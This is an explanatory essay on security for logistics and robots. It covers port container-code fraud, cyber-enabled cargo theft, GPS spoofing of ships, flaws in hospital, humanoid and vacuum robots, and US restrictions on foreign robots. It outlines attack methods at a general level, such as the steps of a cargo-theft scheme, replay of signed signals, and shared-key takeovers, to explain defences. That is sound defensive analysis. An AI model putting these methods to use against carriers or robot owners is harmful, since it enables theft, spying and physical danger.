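Between 2011 and 2013, drug traffickers hid cocaine and heroin in containers of legitimate goods shipped through the port of Antwerp. They relied on hackers to locate the containers, so they needed the port's computers to keep working. The hackers broke into the systems of companies at the port, first with malicious emails and later with recording devices planted in offices. They learned where each container was and how to collect it, and the traffickers sent drivers to fetch containers before the owners came. The companies became suspicious when whole containers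 disappeared.

A simpler method has since spread, in which criminals misuse container reference codes. A shipping line gives each container a code, often called a PIN code, and the port releases the container to a driver who presents it. Police in Rotterdam detected the misuse in 2018, and it later appeared in Antwerp, according to The Maritime Executive's *Europol Says Corruption is Enabling Crime Gangs to Infiltrate Ports*. The criminals need only one corrupt employee to supply the code and one driver, according to findings by Europol, the European Union's police agency, quoted in TradeWinds. Europol estimated that they had moved at least 200 tonnes of cocaine this way.

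The code used in such a theft is genuine and unaltered. In terms of the triad, the failure is one of confidentiality, because the code was meant to be secret. But importers, transport companies, freight forwarders and shipping agents all have access to the codes, and a secret shared so widely is a weak basis for handing over a container. The port could tie each code to a particular driver and truck, so that a thief would have to fake those as well.

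PortNews reports that Europol found code fraud in automated terminals too, where it is an attractive alternative to bribing a chain of port workers, which has become harder. Automation may also leave fewer people to notice that the wrong truck has arrived.

### Cargo thieves with genuine accounts

Thieves in North America have turned to the accounts of trucking companies. The FBI's *Cyber-Enabled Strategic Cargo Theft Surging* (2026) describes how they often work:

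1. They send a freight broker or trucking company an email with a link, for example to a complaint about its service. The link installs ordinary remote-support software, which gives them control of the company's computer.
2. They use the stolen accounts to advertise fake loads on the online boards where truckers look for work, sometimes tens of thousands of them. Truckers who respond receive another malicious link.
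3. Posing as one of these trucking companies, they bid on real loads. They change its contact details in the federal register and update its insurance so that it can carry more valuable goods.
4. They pass the job to a driver who may not know about the theft, with altered shipping papers and a new destination.
5. Accomplices move the goods to another truck and sell them. Sometimes the thieves demand a ransom for revealing where the load is.

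A broker who checks such a booking may find that it came from the trucking company's own account, that the contact details match the federal register and that the driver has the right papers. The same thieves arranged all three, so these are not independent confirmations. The FBI advises companies to verify pickups by a second method. It has to be one the thieves could not have changed, such as calling a phone number the broker has from earlier business, because the number in the register may now be theirs.

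Estimated losses from cargo theft in the United States and Canada rose by 60% in 2025 to nearly $725 million. The number of confirmed thefts rose by 18% and their average value by 36%, to $273,990, so most of the growth came from thieves choosing more valuable loads. These figures include thefts that involved no computer, and the FBI gives no separate total for cyber-enabled thefts.

### False positions at sea

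A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its distance from each satellite from the time the signal takes to arrive:

distance = c × travel time

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 km/s. An error of one microsecond changes the distance by 300 metres. The receiver normally needs four satellites, because it has to work out three coordinates and the error of its own clock.

Jamming drowns satellite navigation signals in noise. The receiver usually loses its position, which the crew can see. Spoofing produces a false position that may look normal. Digital signatures make the signals harder to forge, but an attacker can record signed signals and rebroadcast them. A receiver that accepts the rebroadcast calculates the position of the attacker's recording antenna instead of its own, although every message is genuine and unaltered.

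Large ships also broadcast their positions by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), so that others can avoid them. If spoofing misleads a ship's receiver, the ship can broadcast the wrong position to everyone nearby. Someone can also transmit a false AIS position for a ship while its own navigation works correctly, so a strange track on a map doesn't show what the crew saw.

The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near Jeddah on 10 May 2025. Schuler (2025), in *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding*, reports that an analyst at the tracking company Pole Star Global blamed "GPS jamming" in which attackers introduced fake signals. That technique is usually called spoofing. The evidence of interference is strong. The ship's AIS positions made large jumps, including one to about 80 km inland, according to Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing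 grounding* (2025). Six days after the grounding, the EU's naval mission in the region, EUNAVFOR ASPIDES (2025), told shipping companies of corroborating reports of interference lasting several hours.

There is less evidence that interference caused the grounding. The ship's operator, MSC, had not publicly confirmed this cause when Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* appeared. The shipping association BIMCO writes only that a ship "allegedly" ran aground after spoofing. A crew should notice if their ship's reported position jumps to a place 80 km inland, so a smaller error that they might miss would be more likely to put a ship on a reef.

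Similar caution applies to other accidents. Windward's *GPS Jamming Falsely Placed VLCC Front Eagle in Iran Prior to Collision*, from a company that sells maritime data, shows that an oil tanker's reported position was false before the tanker hit another ship in June 2025, but it doesn't show that the false position caused the collision. In March 2025, the container ship Solong hit a tanker, the Stena Immaculate, and some people suspected spoofing. RNTF's *Recent US Navy collisions at sea* (2025), a post by a foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS, raises the possibility but adds that a reconstruction from AIS data seemed to show no interference, with the Solong's track leading straight to the tanker.

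In the best-documented recent case, an air ambulance crashed into a mountain in New Mexico on 14 May 2026, killing four people. According to a bulletin from the US Department of the Interior (2026), federal investigators confirmed that the US military was jamming GPS in the area and that this may have contributed to the crew's loss of navigation. But pilots had advance warning of the jamming, and Newsday (2026) reports that experts think the crew should still have been able to land safely. The investigators do not expect to name a cause until 2027.

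GPS interference is widespread, though few accidents are clearly due to it. RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) reports on research at Georgia Tech. According to Haley and Goward's *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (2026), seven ships approaching the Californian port of Long Beach reported interference on one night in January 2026. The British government now advises sailors to practise navigating without satellites, according to Yachting Monthly's *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (2026).

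### Robots that carry medicine and meals

In some cases, ordinary access control would have been enough. In 2022, the security company Cynerio announced five flaws, named JekyllBot:5, in the system that controls Aethon's TUG robots. These robots carry medicines and supplies around hospitals, opening doors and taking lifts by themselves. According to CISA's *Aethon TUG Home Base Server*, an attacker could take control of the robots without logging in. Other flaws let the attacker create administrator accounts, copy scrambled passwords, or run malicious code in the browsers of staff who used the control pages.

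Fudzilla, citing TechCrunch, reports that an attacker could have steered a robot with a joystick-style control, operated door locks and lifts, and opened medication drawers. TechNation published Cynerio's list of possible consequences, which includes delayed medicines, obstructed lifts, collisions with staff and spying through the robots' cameras. CISA knew of no public program that exploited the flaws.

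Aethon fixed the flaws in version 24 of its server software, and some hospitals' robots also needed new firmware and an updated operating system. The company adjusted firewalls to keep outsiders from reaching vulnerable robots during the repairs, and checked every site that used the product.

A related flaw affected robots from Pudu, a Chinese company whose machines serve food in restaurants and deliver medicines in hospitals. *I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company* (BobDaHacker, 2025) reports that Pudu's system checked whether a user had logged in but not which robots the user owned, so anyone with a valid login could send any Pudu robot anywhere. The researcher first accused Pudu of ignoring reports of the flaw, but later wrote that the company had not received the early emails and had started fixing the problem once it learned of it.

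Neither company checked whether the sender was authorized to give the command, a check any defender of the triad would demand. Even without this authorization check, checking the command against the physical situation would have limited the damage. For example, a robot could keep its medication drawer locked unless it was at the right ward and a nurse had held a badge to it.

### Ten forklifts and one exit

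Suppose the warehouse has ten of the driverless forklifts, and its dispatching computer sends them all to the same pickup point at the end of an aisle. The commands have valid signatures. Each forklift keeps to the permitted lanes, stays below 2 m/s, keeps its distance from the one in front and stops for people.

A waiting forklift takes up 3 metres of the aisle, including the gap in front of it. There is an emergency exit on one side of the aisle, 20 metres back from the pickup point. Six forklifts form an 18-metre queue and leave the exit clear. The seventh stops between 18 and 21 metres from the pickup point, in front of the exit. All ten form a 30-metre queue.

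If a fire breaks out, workers will crowd around the blocked door. The forklifts' scanners will then detect people within 1.5 metres and keep the brakes on, so the safety function that prevents collisions also keeps the exit blocked. An emergency stop for the whole fleet would have the same effect.

No individual forklift could have found the problem by checking its own command. If Sᵢ means that forklift i is behaving safely and G means that people can get out of the building, then

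S₁ and S₂ and … and S₁₀

can all be true while G is false. Security therefore needs a further goal: before the system releases a command, it must check the physical result of that command together with all the others in force. For the exit, the rule is

3 × (forklifts in the aisle + forklifts on their way + the one asking to enter) ≤ 20

which allows at most six. The forklifts on their way have to count, because otherwise ten commands sent in the same second would each pass the check while the aisle was still empty.

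Current technical rules leave this check to whoever builds the fleet's control system. VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), a widely applicable specification from the German car industry, explicitly excludes safety requirements, traffic management and cybersecurity measures. The central computer stores which robots may use which routes but does not send this information to the robots. It only leaves forbidden routes out of their orders, so a robot cannot detect a forbidden route that an intruder adds. Cutting the network might not help, because a disconnected robot continues to the last point for which it has clearance.

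The specification's "release zone" could help. A robot must ask permission before entering one, even if its order already leads through it, and must stay out if no answer comes in time. The company could make the aisle a release zone with room for six forklifts. But the central computer grants the permissions, so an intruder who controls it could approve all ten forklifts. A sensor at the aisle entrance could count the forklifts separately and keep the seventh out through a circuit that the central computer can't change.

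Researchers have so far concentrated on collisions and on deadlocks, in which robots block one another indefinitely. *No Need to Stop the Fleet* (Ogorelysheva, Howar and Chen, 2026) proposes closing off only the area around a fault, called a dead zone, while the rest of the fleet keeps working. In the simpler version, robots whose routes cross the zone continue as planned until they enter it, then stop. In the other, robots far enough away go round it anticlockwise, and the paper proves that these detours cause no collisions if the robots keep a minimum distance apart.

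Their safety condition is that no two robots may occupy the same square or swap squares, so ten forklifts queuing past a fire exit satisfy it. The simpler version could even make matters worse if an intruder announced a false dead zone in front of the exit, because forklifts with routes through that spot would drive there and stay.

*HoLA Robots* (2023) deals with a robot that leaves its route and lies about its position. Each robot reports which neighbours it can see, so the central computer can check each robot's claims against its neighbours' reports. The computer also announces only a short stretch of the plan at a time, so a hijacked robot can't plan far ahead. The researchers proved that these measures stop certain attackers who want to remain undetected. They would not stop the attack on the ten forklifts, which all report their true positions while following bad orders.

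### What cross-checks catch

Companies can compare records with the physical world in several ways, each with its own gaps:

| Cross-check | What it can reveal | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent positioning | A position that conflicts with radar, landmarks or other signals | Extra equipment and trained crew | A slow error where there is nothing to compare |
| Numbered seal on a container | Someone has opened the doors since sealing | Staff time to read and compare the number | Goods hidden before sealing, or a copied seal |
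| Weighing | Contents much heavier or lighter than declared | Scales and a short delay | A small addition, or a swap of equal weight |
| Opening and counting | Missing, extra or wrong goods | Labour and long delays | Everything in the containers that nobody opens |

Duplicate equipment is a poor cross-check if the crew relies on only one copy. gCaptain's *Near Grounding Incident in Great Barrier Reef Attributed to GPS Malfunction* describes a ship with three GPS units, where a fault in one put the wrong position on every display. The ship came within 200 metres of a reef that ships normally pass at about 1,500 metres. The pilot first noticed the danger when a light on the reef showed red, which meant the ship was in the wrong sector.

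Software could easily reject a jump of 80 km in one minute, because the ship would have to travel at more than 1,300 m/s. A spoofer who shifted the position at 1 m/s would be much harder to catch. After 25 minutes the error would be 1,500 metres, and a crew that checked the position only against the ship's compass and its speed through the water could mistake the error for an ocean current. Radar could reveal the error near land. Farther out, the ship would need other signals, such as those from communications satellites, which The Maritime Executive's *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals* discusses as a substitute for GPS.

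Weighing has exposed at least one large drug shipment. OCCRP's *Inside Job*, an investigation of a hacker who worked for cocaine traffickers, describes a container of ornamental plants that Costa Rican police opened because its weight did not match the declared figure. Along with the plants, the container held 5,048 packages, most of them containing cocaine. But 250 kg of drugs in a 25-tonne container would fall within the margin of error of a scale accurate to 1%.

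Opening containers is the most informative check and the hardest to extend. European ports handle over 90 million containers a year and can physically inspect between 2% and 10% of them, according to eucrim's *Criminal Infiltration of EU Ports*. If inspectors open a share p at random, the chance that k smuggled containers all get through is

(1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 5%, a gang that sends ten containers has a 60% chance of losing none. Its actual chance is higher, because gangs choose shipments that inspectors are less likely to open.

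The check on truck pickups is much cheaper. If a phone call to a known number costs $10 in staff time, it pays for itself if it prevents one theft of average value in about every 27,000 pickups. The call will not help if the employee who makes it is working with the thieves, so a company that ships very valuable goods might have a second person confirm the pickup.

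## Whether confidentiality matters less for robots

The warehouse might have a cold store with a wireless thermometer that reports −18 °C to a computer every minute. If an outsider reads the report, nobody gets hurt and the food stays frozen, but if the outsider changes the reported temperature to −30 °C, the computer may switch off the cooling and ruin the stock. Examples like this explain why NIST's guide and many engineers rank confidentiality last for machines.

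### The case for ranking it last

A machine can check a message without hiding it. Suppose the thermometer and the computer share a secret key K. The thermometer attaches to each message m a short code

tag = f(K, m)

where f is a function whose result nobody can predict without K. The computer calculates the same code and rejects the message if the two differ. The temperature itself can travel in the open.

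Encrypting the message as well adds delay, but as with checking signatures, delay is usually a less serious problem than failures. When a key has expired, the forklift can still read an unencrypted stop command with an invalid tag and obey it to be safe, but it can't obey a stop command that it can't decrypt. Encryption also hides traffic from the staff who monitor the network for intruders.

Even drive commands usually don't need to be secret. An attacker could record a genuine command and resend it later, as Halperin and colleagues did with the heart implant. Encryption alone wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need to understand a message to replay it. The usual remedy is to include a counter in each message, so that the forklift rejects any number it has already received.

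This is a good argument for leaving many messages unencrypted, but it depends on K staying secret.

### Why keys have to stay secret

Anyone who learns K can calculate a valid tag for any message. If the forklift uses such a key to authenticate commands, it can't distinguish the dispatcher's orders from those of an intruder who has the key. A company that puts integrity first therefore has to keep its keys confidential, whether or not it keeps temperatures confidential.

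Digital signatures reduce the number of places where a secret can leak. The dispatcher signs commands with a private key, and the forklift needs only the public key to check the signatures. A thief who takes the forklift apart can't use the public key to sign commands.

Sharing one secret key across a fleet has the opposite effect. Suppose a manufacturer has sold 10,000 robots, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that somebody extracts its key. With separate keys, the manufacturer should expect to lose control of one robot a year. With a shared key, the chance that at least one robot gives it away is

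1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%

and one leak exposes all 10,000.

### The Unitree flaws

Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found such a key in robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. Its humanoids used the same built-in key to protect the Bluetooth messages that set up their Wi-Fi. Anyone nearby could take full control of a robot's computer by combining the key with a flaw in how the robots handled these messages. The researchers still considered the security of Unitree's G1 humanoid the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot.

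In August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two more flaws in the G1 EDU, which Unitree sells as a separate model. The three flaws differed in who could use them:

| Flaw | Who could take control | From where |
|---|---|---|
| Shared key, September 2025 | Anyone who knew the key | Bluetooth range, usually tens of metres at most |
| CVE-2026-76639 | Someone connected to the robot | A network cable or the robot's own Wi-Fi |
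| CVE-2026-76640 | Until July 2026, anyone with a Unitree account | Bluetooth range, with help from Unitree's cloud service |

The Bluetooth attack of 2026 shows that a separate key for each robot is not enough. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), Unitree's cloud service let a user recover the key of somebody else's robot because it checked that the account was valid but not that it owned the robot. Protecting the keys would have solved only part of the problem, because the other flaw did not depend on them. *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots* (Laskov, 2026) describes both flaws as open to unauthenticated attackers.

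The repairs are also only partly confirmed:

- IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reported that the 2025 weaknesses were still in the firmware on 20 September of that year.
- Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud service in July 2026. An attacker who already had a robot's key could still use the Bluetooth route when Laflamme published his findings.
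- Unitree released firmware version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September 2026. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) says that it reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme had not checked.

In both years, researchers warned that a hacked robot could take over others within Bluetooth range. Laflamme's test with two robots in one room showed that the attack can spread, but not how far it would spread among robots that are rarely close together.

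### What maps and logs tell an attacker

Stolen logs can't injure anybody by themselves, but they can help an intruder who can already send commands work out which ones would do the most damage and when to send them. Suppose someone can disable a forklift's brake for a few seconds before the supervisor notices. If a worker is in the forklift's path 1% of the time, an attack at a random moment has about a 1% chance of endangering anyone. If the intruder learns from the logs that a team crosses aisle 6 at 2 p.m. every day, an attack timed for that crossing might have a 50% chance.

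Earlier cases support this argument. The attacker Liu, Ning and Reiter describe needed to know the grid's layout, and the one Krotofil describes had to watch the plant before choosing when to attack.

Still, a company can't rely on keeping this knowledge secret. Former insiders such as Vitek Boden already have it, and intruders such as the Triton group can stay in a network long enough to collect it. Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography is that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A speed limit built into the forklift's gears meets that standard, because knowing how the gears work doesn't let the intruder make the forklift go faster.

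Secrecy can also reduce safety. Firefighters need the map of the building, and independent researchers found the Unitree flaws by examining how the robots worked. It makes sense to give maps and logs only to people who need them, and to design the forklift as if an intruder had read them all.

### Data flows from a humanoid

Some robots routinely send information to their manufacturers, with no break-in involved. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues recorded a G1's communications for ten minutes on 9 September 2025. The robot sent a status report of about 4.5 kilobytes every five minutes without notifying its operator. The reports covered the battery, the robot's orientation, the force and temperature at every joint, and which software services were running.

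The paper calls the robot a "trojan horse" for surveillance, but the researchers acknowledge that they could not confirm that it sent audio or video to outside servers. They also give data rates of about 1.03 and 0.39 megabits per second for the connections to two servers, which do not fit the reports they captured. At most, those reports amount to

4,600 bytes × 8 / 300 seconds ≈ 123 bits per second

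The higher published rate is about 8,400 times the lower one. At 123 bits per second, the robot would send 1.3 megabytes a day, far too little for useful video. At 1.03 megabits per second, it would send about 11 gigabytes a day, enough for continuous video of modest quality. The paper does not explain the difference, so it is unclear whether the G1 sends pictures to its maker.

The paper describes the servers as Chinese infrastructure, but Unitree says its robots' data stay in the United States, according to The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters*. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which developed the AI security software the paper promotes, so an independent measurement would be valuable.

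There is better evidence that someone on the robot's local network could record its camera, microphone and laser-scanner data without help from Unitree, because the data travel unencrypted between the robot's internal programs.

Keeping the robot offline would prevent most leaks, but *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, guidance from the Czech research institute CIIRC, notes that this means losing functions such as remote control and updates. Staff would then have to install any security fixes by hand. As a compromise for robots that use language models, the guidance suggests running the models on a nearby computer in the same protected part of the network.

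### Cameras in the home

Researchers have studied this danger in household robots since at least 2009, when Tamara Denning and colleagues at the University of Washington tested three robots sold for home use and found that outsiders could intercept login details or video from some of them. Those robots were mostly toys, but millions of homes have since acquired robot vacuum cleaners that carry cameras and make detailed floor plans.

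FindLaw reports that in early 2026, Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, accidentally found a way to see the camera feeds and maps of about 7,000 other people's DJI Romo vacuums. He told DJI.

Another researcher, known as tokay0, found a similar problem in Shark vacuums. Each vacuum had its own digital certificate for identifying itself to the cloud service, but someone who extracted the certificate from one vacuum could use it to send commands to others in the same cloud region. He bought two vacuums and used the certificate from one to take control of the other. On models with the necessary hardware, he could also get the live camera feed, stored map and Wi-Fi password. The manufacturer, SharkNinja, had fixed the cloud service by 20 July 2026, and there is no public evidence that criminals had used the flaw.

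The researcher saw over 1.5 million Shark serial numbers in one region within 24 hours, and about 674,000 of those vacuums sent a reply associated with the command feature. The second figure roughly measures how many vacuums could have been exposed, not how many were hacked. One leaked certificate could have done so much damage because the service let anyone holding one vacuum's certificate control other people's vacuums. Limiting each certificate to its own vacuum would have contained the leak.

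For household robots such as vacuums, confidentiality matters more than preventing physical injury. A 4 kg vacuum moving at 0.3 m/s has about 0.18 joules of kinetic energy, compared with 4,000 for a two-tonne forklift moving at 2 m/s, so a hijacked vacuum is unlikely to injure anyone by hitting them. But footage from its camera could help a blackmailer or a stalker, and its map and cleaning schedule could help a burglar choose a house and a time. This harm can occur even while the vacuum is cleaning normally.

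### The American restrictions on foreign robots

On 28 July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security. Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before a company can import or sell them in the United States, and equipment on the list can't get it.

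In its public notice, the FCC (2026) says it had to act after government agencies convened by the White House determined that the robots were a risk. The agencies said that dependence on foreign suppliers could disrupt the economy and national security, and that networked robots could endanger critical infrastructure and people. They warned that attackers could use the robots' data to spy on Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots". According to The Decoder, the agencies also mentioned insecure over-the-air updates, and laws in some countries that forbid companies to tell customers about security flaws.

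The agencies cited the vacuum exposure of early 2026, the Unitree flaw of September 2025 and a report of a possible pre-installed backdoor in robot dogs. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) sets out the definition of a covered robot. The robot must meet all of these conditions:

- It moves along the ground and operates at a distance from a human operator.
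- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station.
- It has a sensor that perceives its surroundings and a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second.
- It has software, on board or elsewhere, that controls its navigation, data collection or remote operation.

The definition includes most robot vacuums but excludes road vehicles, trains, drones, underwater vehicles, regulated medical devices and fixed industrial arms. The arm that Quarta and colleagues hacked would be exempt, although it could hurt someone far more easily than a vacuum. According to Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), which reports on guidance of 20 August, driverless warehouse trucks may be covered even if they follow fixed paths. A new foreign-made model of the forklift would therefore probably need an exemption.

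"Foreign-produced" covers more than Chinese robots. According to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), a robot counts as foreign-produced unless it is manufactured in the United States and American components make up more than 65% of the cost of its parts, rising to 75% in 2029. Parts from allied countries do not count as American.

According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), the restrictions let people keep using robots they own, let companies keep importing and selling models the FCC has already authorised, and don't affect purchases by the federal government. The Department of War can approve other robots, but manufacturers must apply by 1 January 2028. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) allows software and firmware updates for models authorised earlier until at least 1 January 2029.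 Without this waiver, the FCC's rules would have blocked even security patches for those models.

Some American manufacturers welcomed the decision. Demaitre (2026), in *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports*, quotes Evan Beard, head of the robot maker Standard Bots, who had lobbied for such a measure and whose company competes with foreign suppliers. Others objected:

- Georg Stieler, a robotics consultant, warned that startups and researchers would lose access to future low-cost Chinese robots before comparable Western ones existed. The FCC has also proposed cutting the number of foreign robots that may enter the country for research and development from 4,000 to 40.
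- Rueben Scriven, a market analyst, said the ban could hinder American companies that want to manufacture abroad.
- A representative of the security company BreachLock objected that robots already in use have the same remote access and depend on the same kind of updates. ClearanceJobs' *FCC Blocks New Foreign Made Robots Over Security Risks* (2026) quotes his description of the ban as "a procurement policy dressed up as a security measure".
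- The Decoder, citing The Verge, reports that the exemption process asks where a robot comes from and what its maker will produce in America, but asks no security questions.

The best argument for considering a robot's origin is that its manufacturer usually controls the updates. If a government could force the manufacturer to send a malicious one, the robot would accept it as genuine, and neither strong encryption nor a well-protected key would help. But the vacuum and Unitree cases were mistakes that strangers could exploit, and a robot built in the United States could have the same mistakes. SharkNinja and Ghost Robotics are both American companies, and Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 robot dog let anyone on its internal Wi-Fi watch its camera feeds and steer it without a login. Spain's cybersecurity agency had no fix to report for that flaw.

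A rule requiring separate keys for each robot, limits on what each key can do, and independent tests would address these flaws wherever the robot was made. It would protect less against a hostile manufacturer, so there is a case for both kinds of rule. The exemption process would be much more useful if it examined the robot's security.

### When confidentiality can rank last

The right priority depends on what someone could do with the information and whether its owner could undo the loss:

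| Information | How its loss leads to harm | Can the owner undo the loss? | Can its secrecy rank last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands and routine readings | An outsider replays them or learns the machine's habits. | Most soon go out of date. | Usually, if tags and counters protect them |
| Keys and passwords | The machine obeys an outsider's orders. | The owner can replace them, but can't reverse an injury. | No |
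| Maps, settings and logs | An intruder chooses the most damaging time, place or command. | Rarely, because moving the aisles is expensive. | Only if physical limits rule out the worst harm |
| Personal data | Someone uses them for spying, blackmail, stalking or burglary. | No, because copies can spread. | Only if the robot collects almost none |

A cold-store thermometer can send its readings unencrypted, as long as its authentication key stays secret. Confidentiality should come first for a robot vacuum with a camera in a bedroom.

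The forklift needs different rules for different data. Its stop commands should work even when encryption fails, its encryption keys should differ from those of every other forklift, and only staff who plan routes or investigate accidents should see its detailed logs. If it needs a camera only to detect workers, it can process the images on board and delete them within seconds. An intruder might still watch the live video but could not copy months of recordings.
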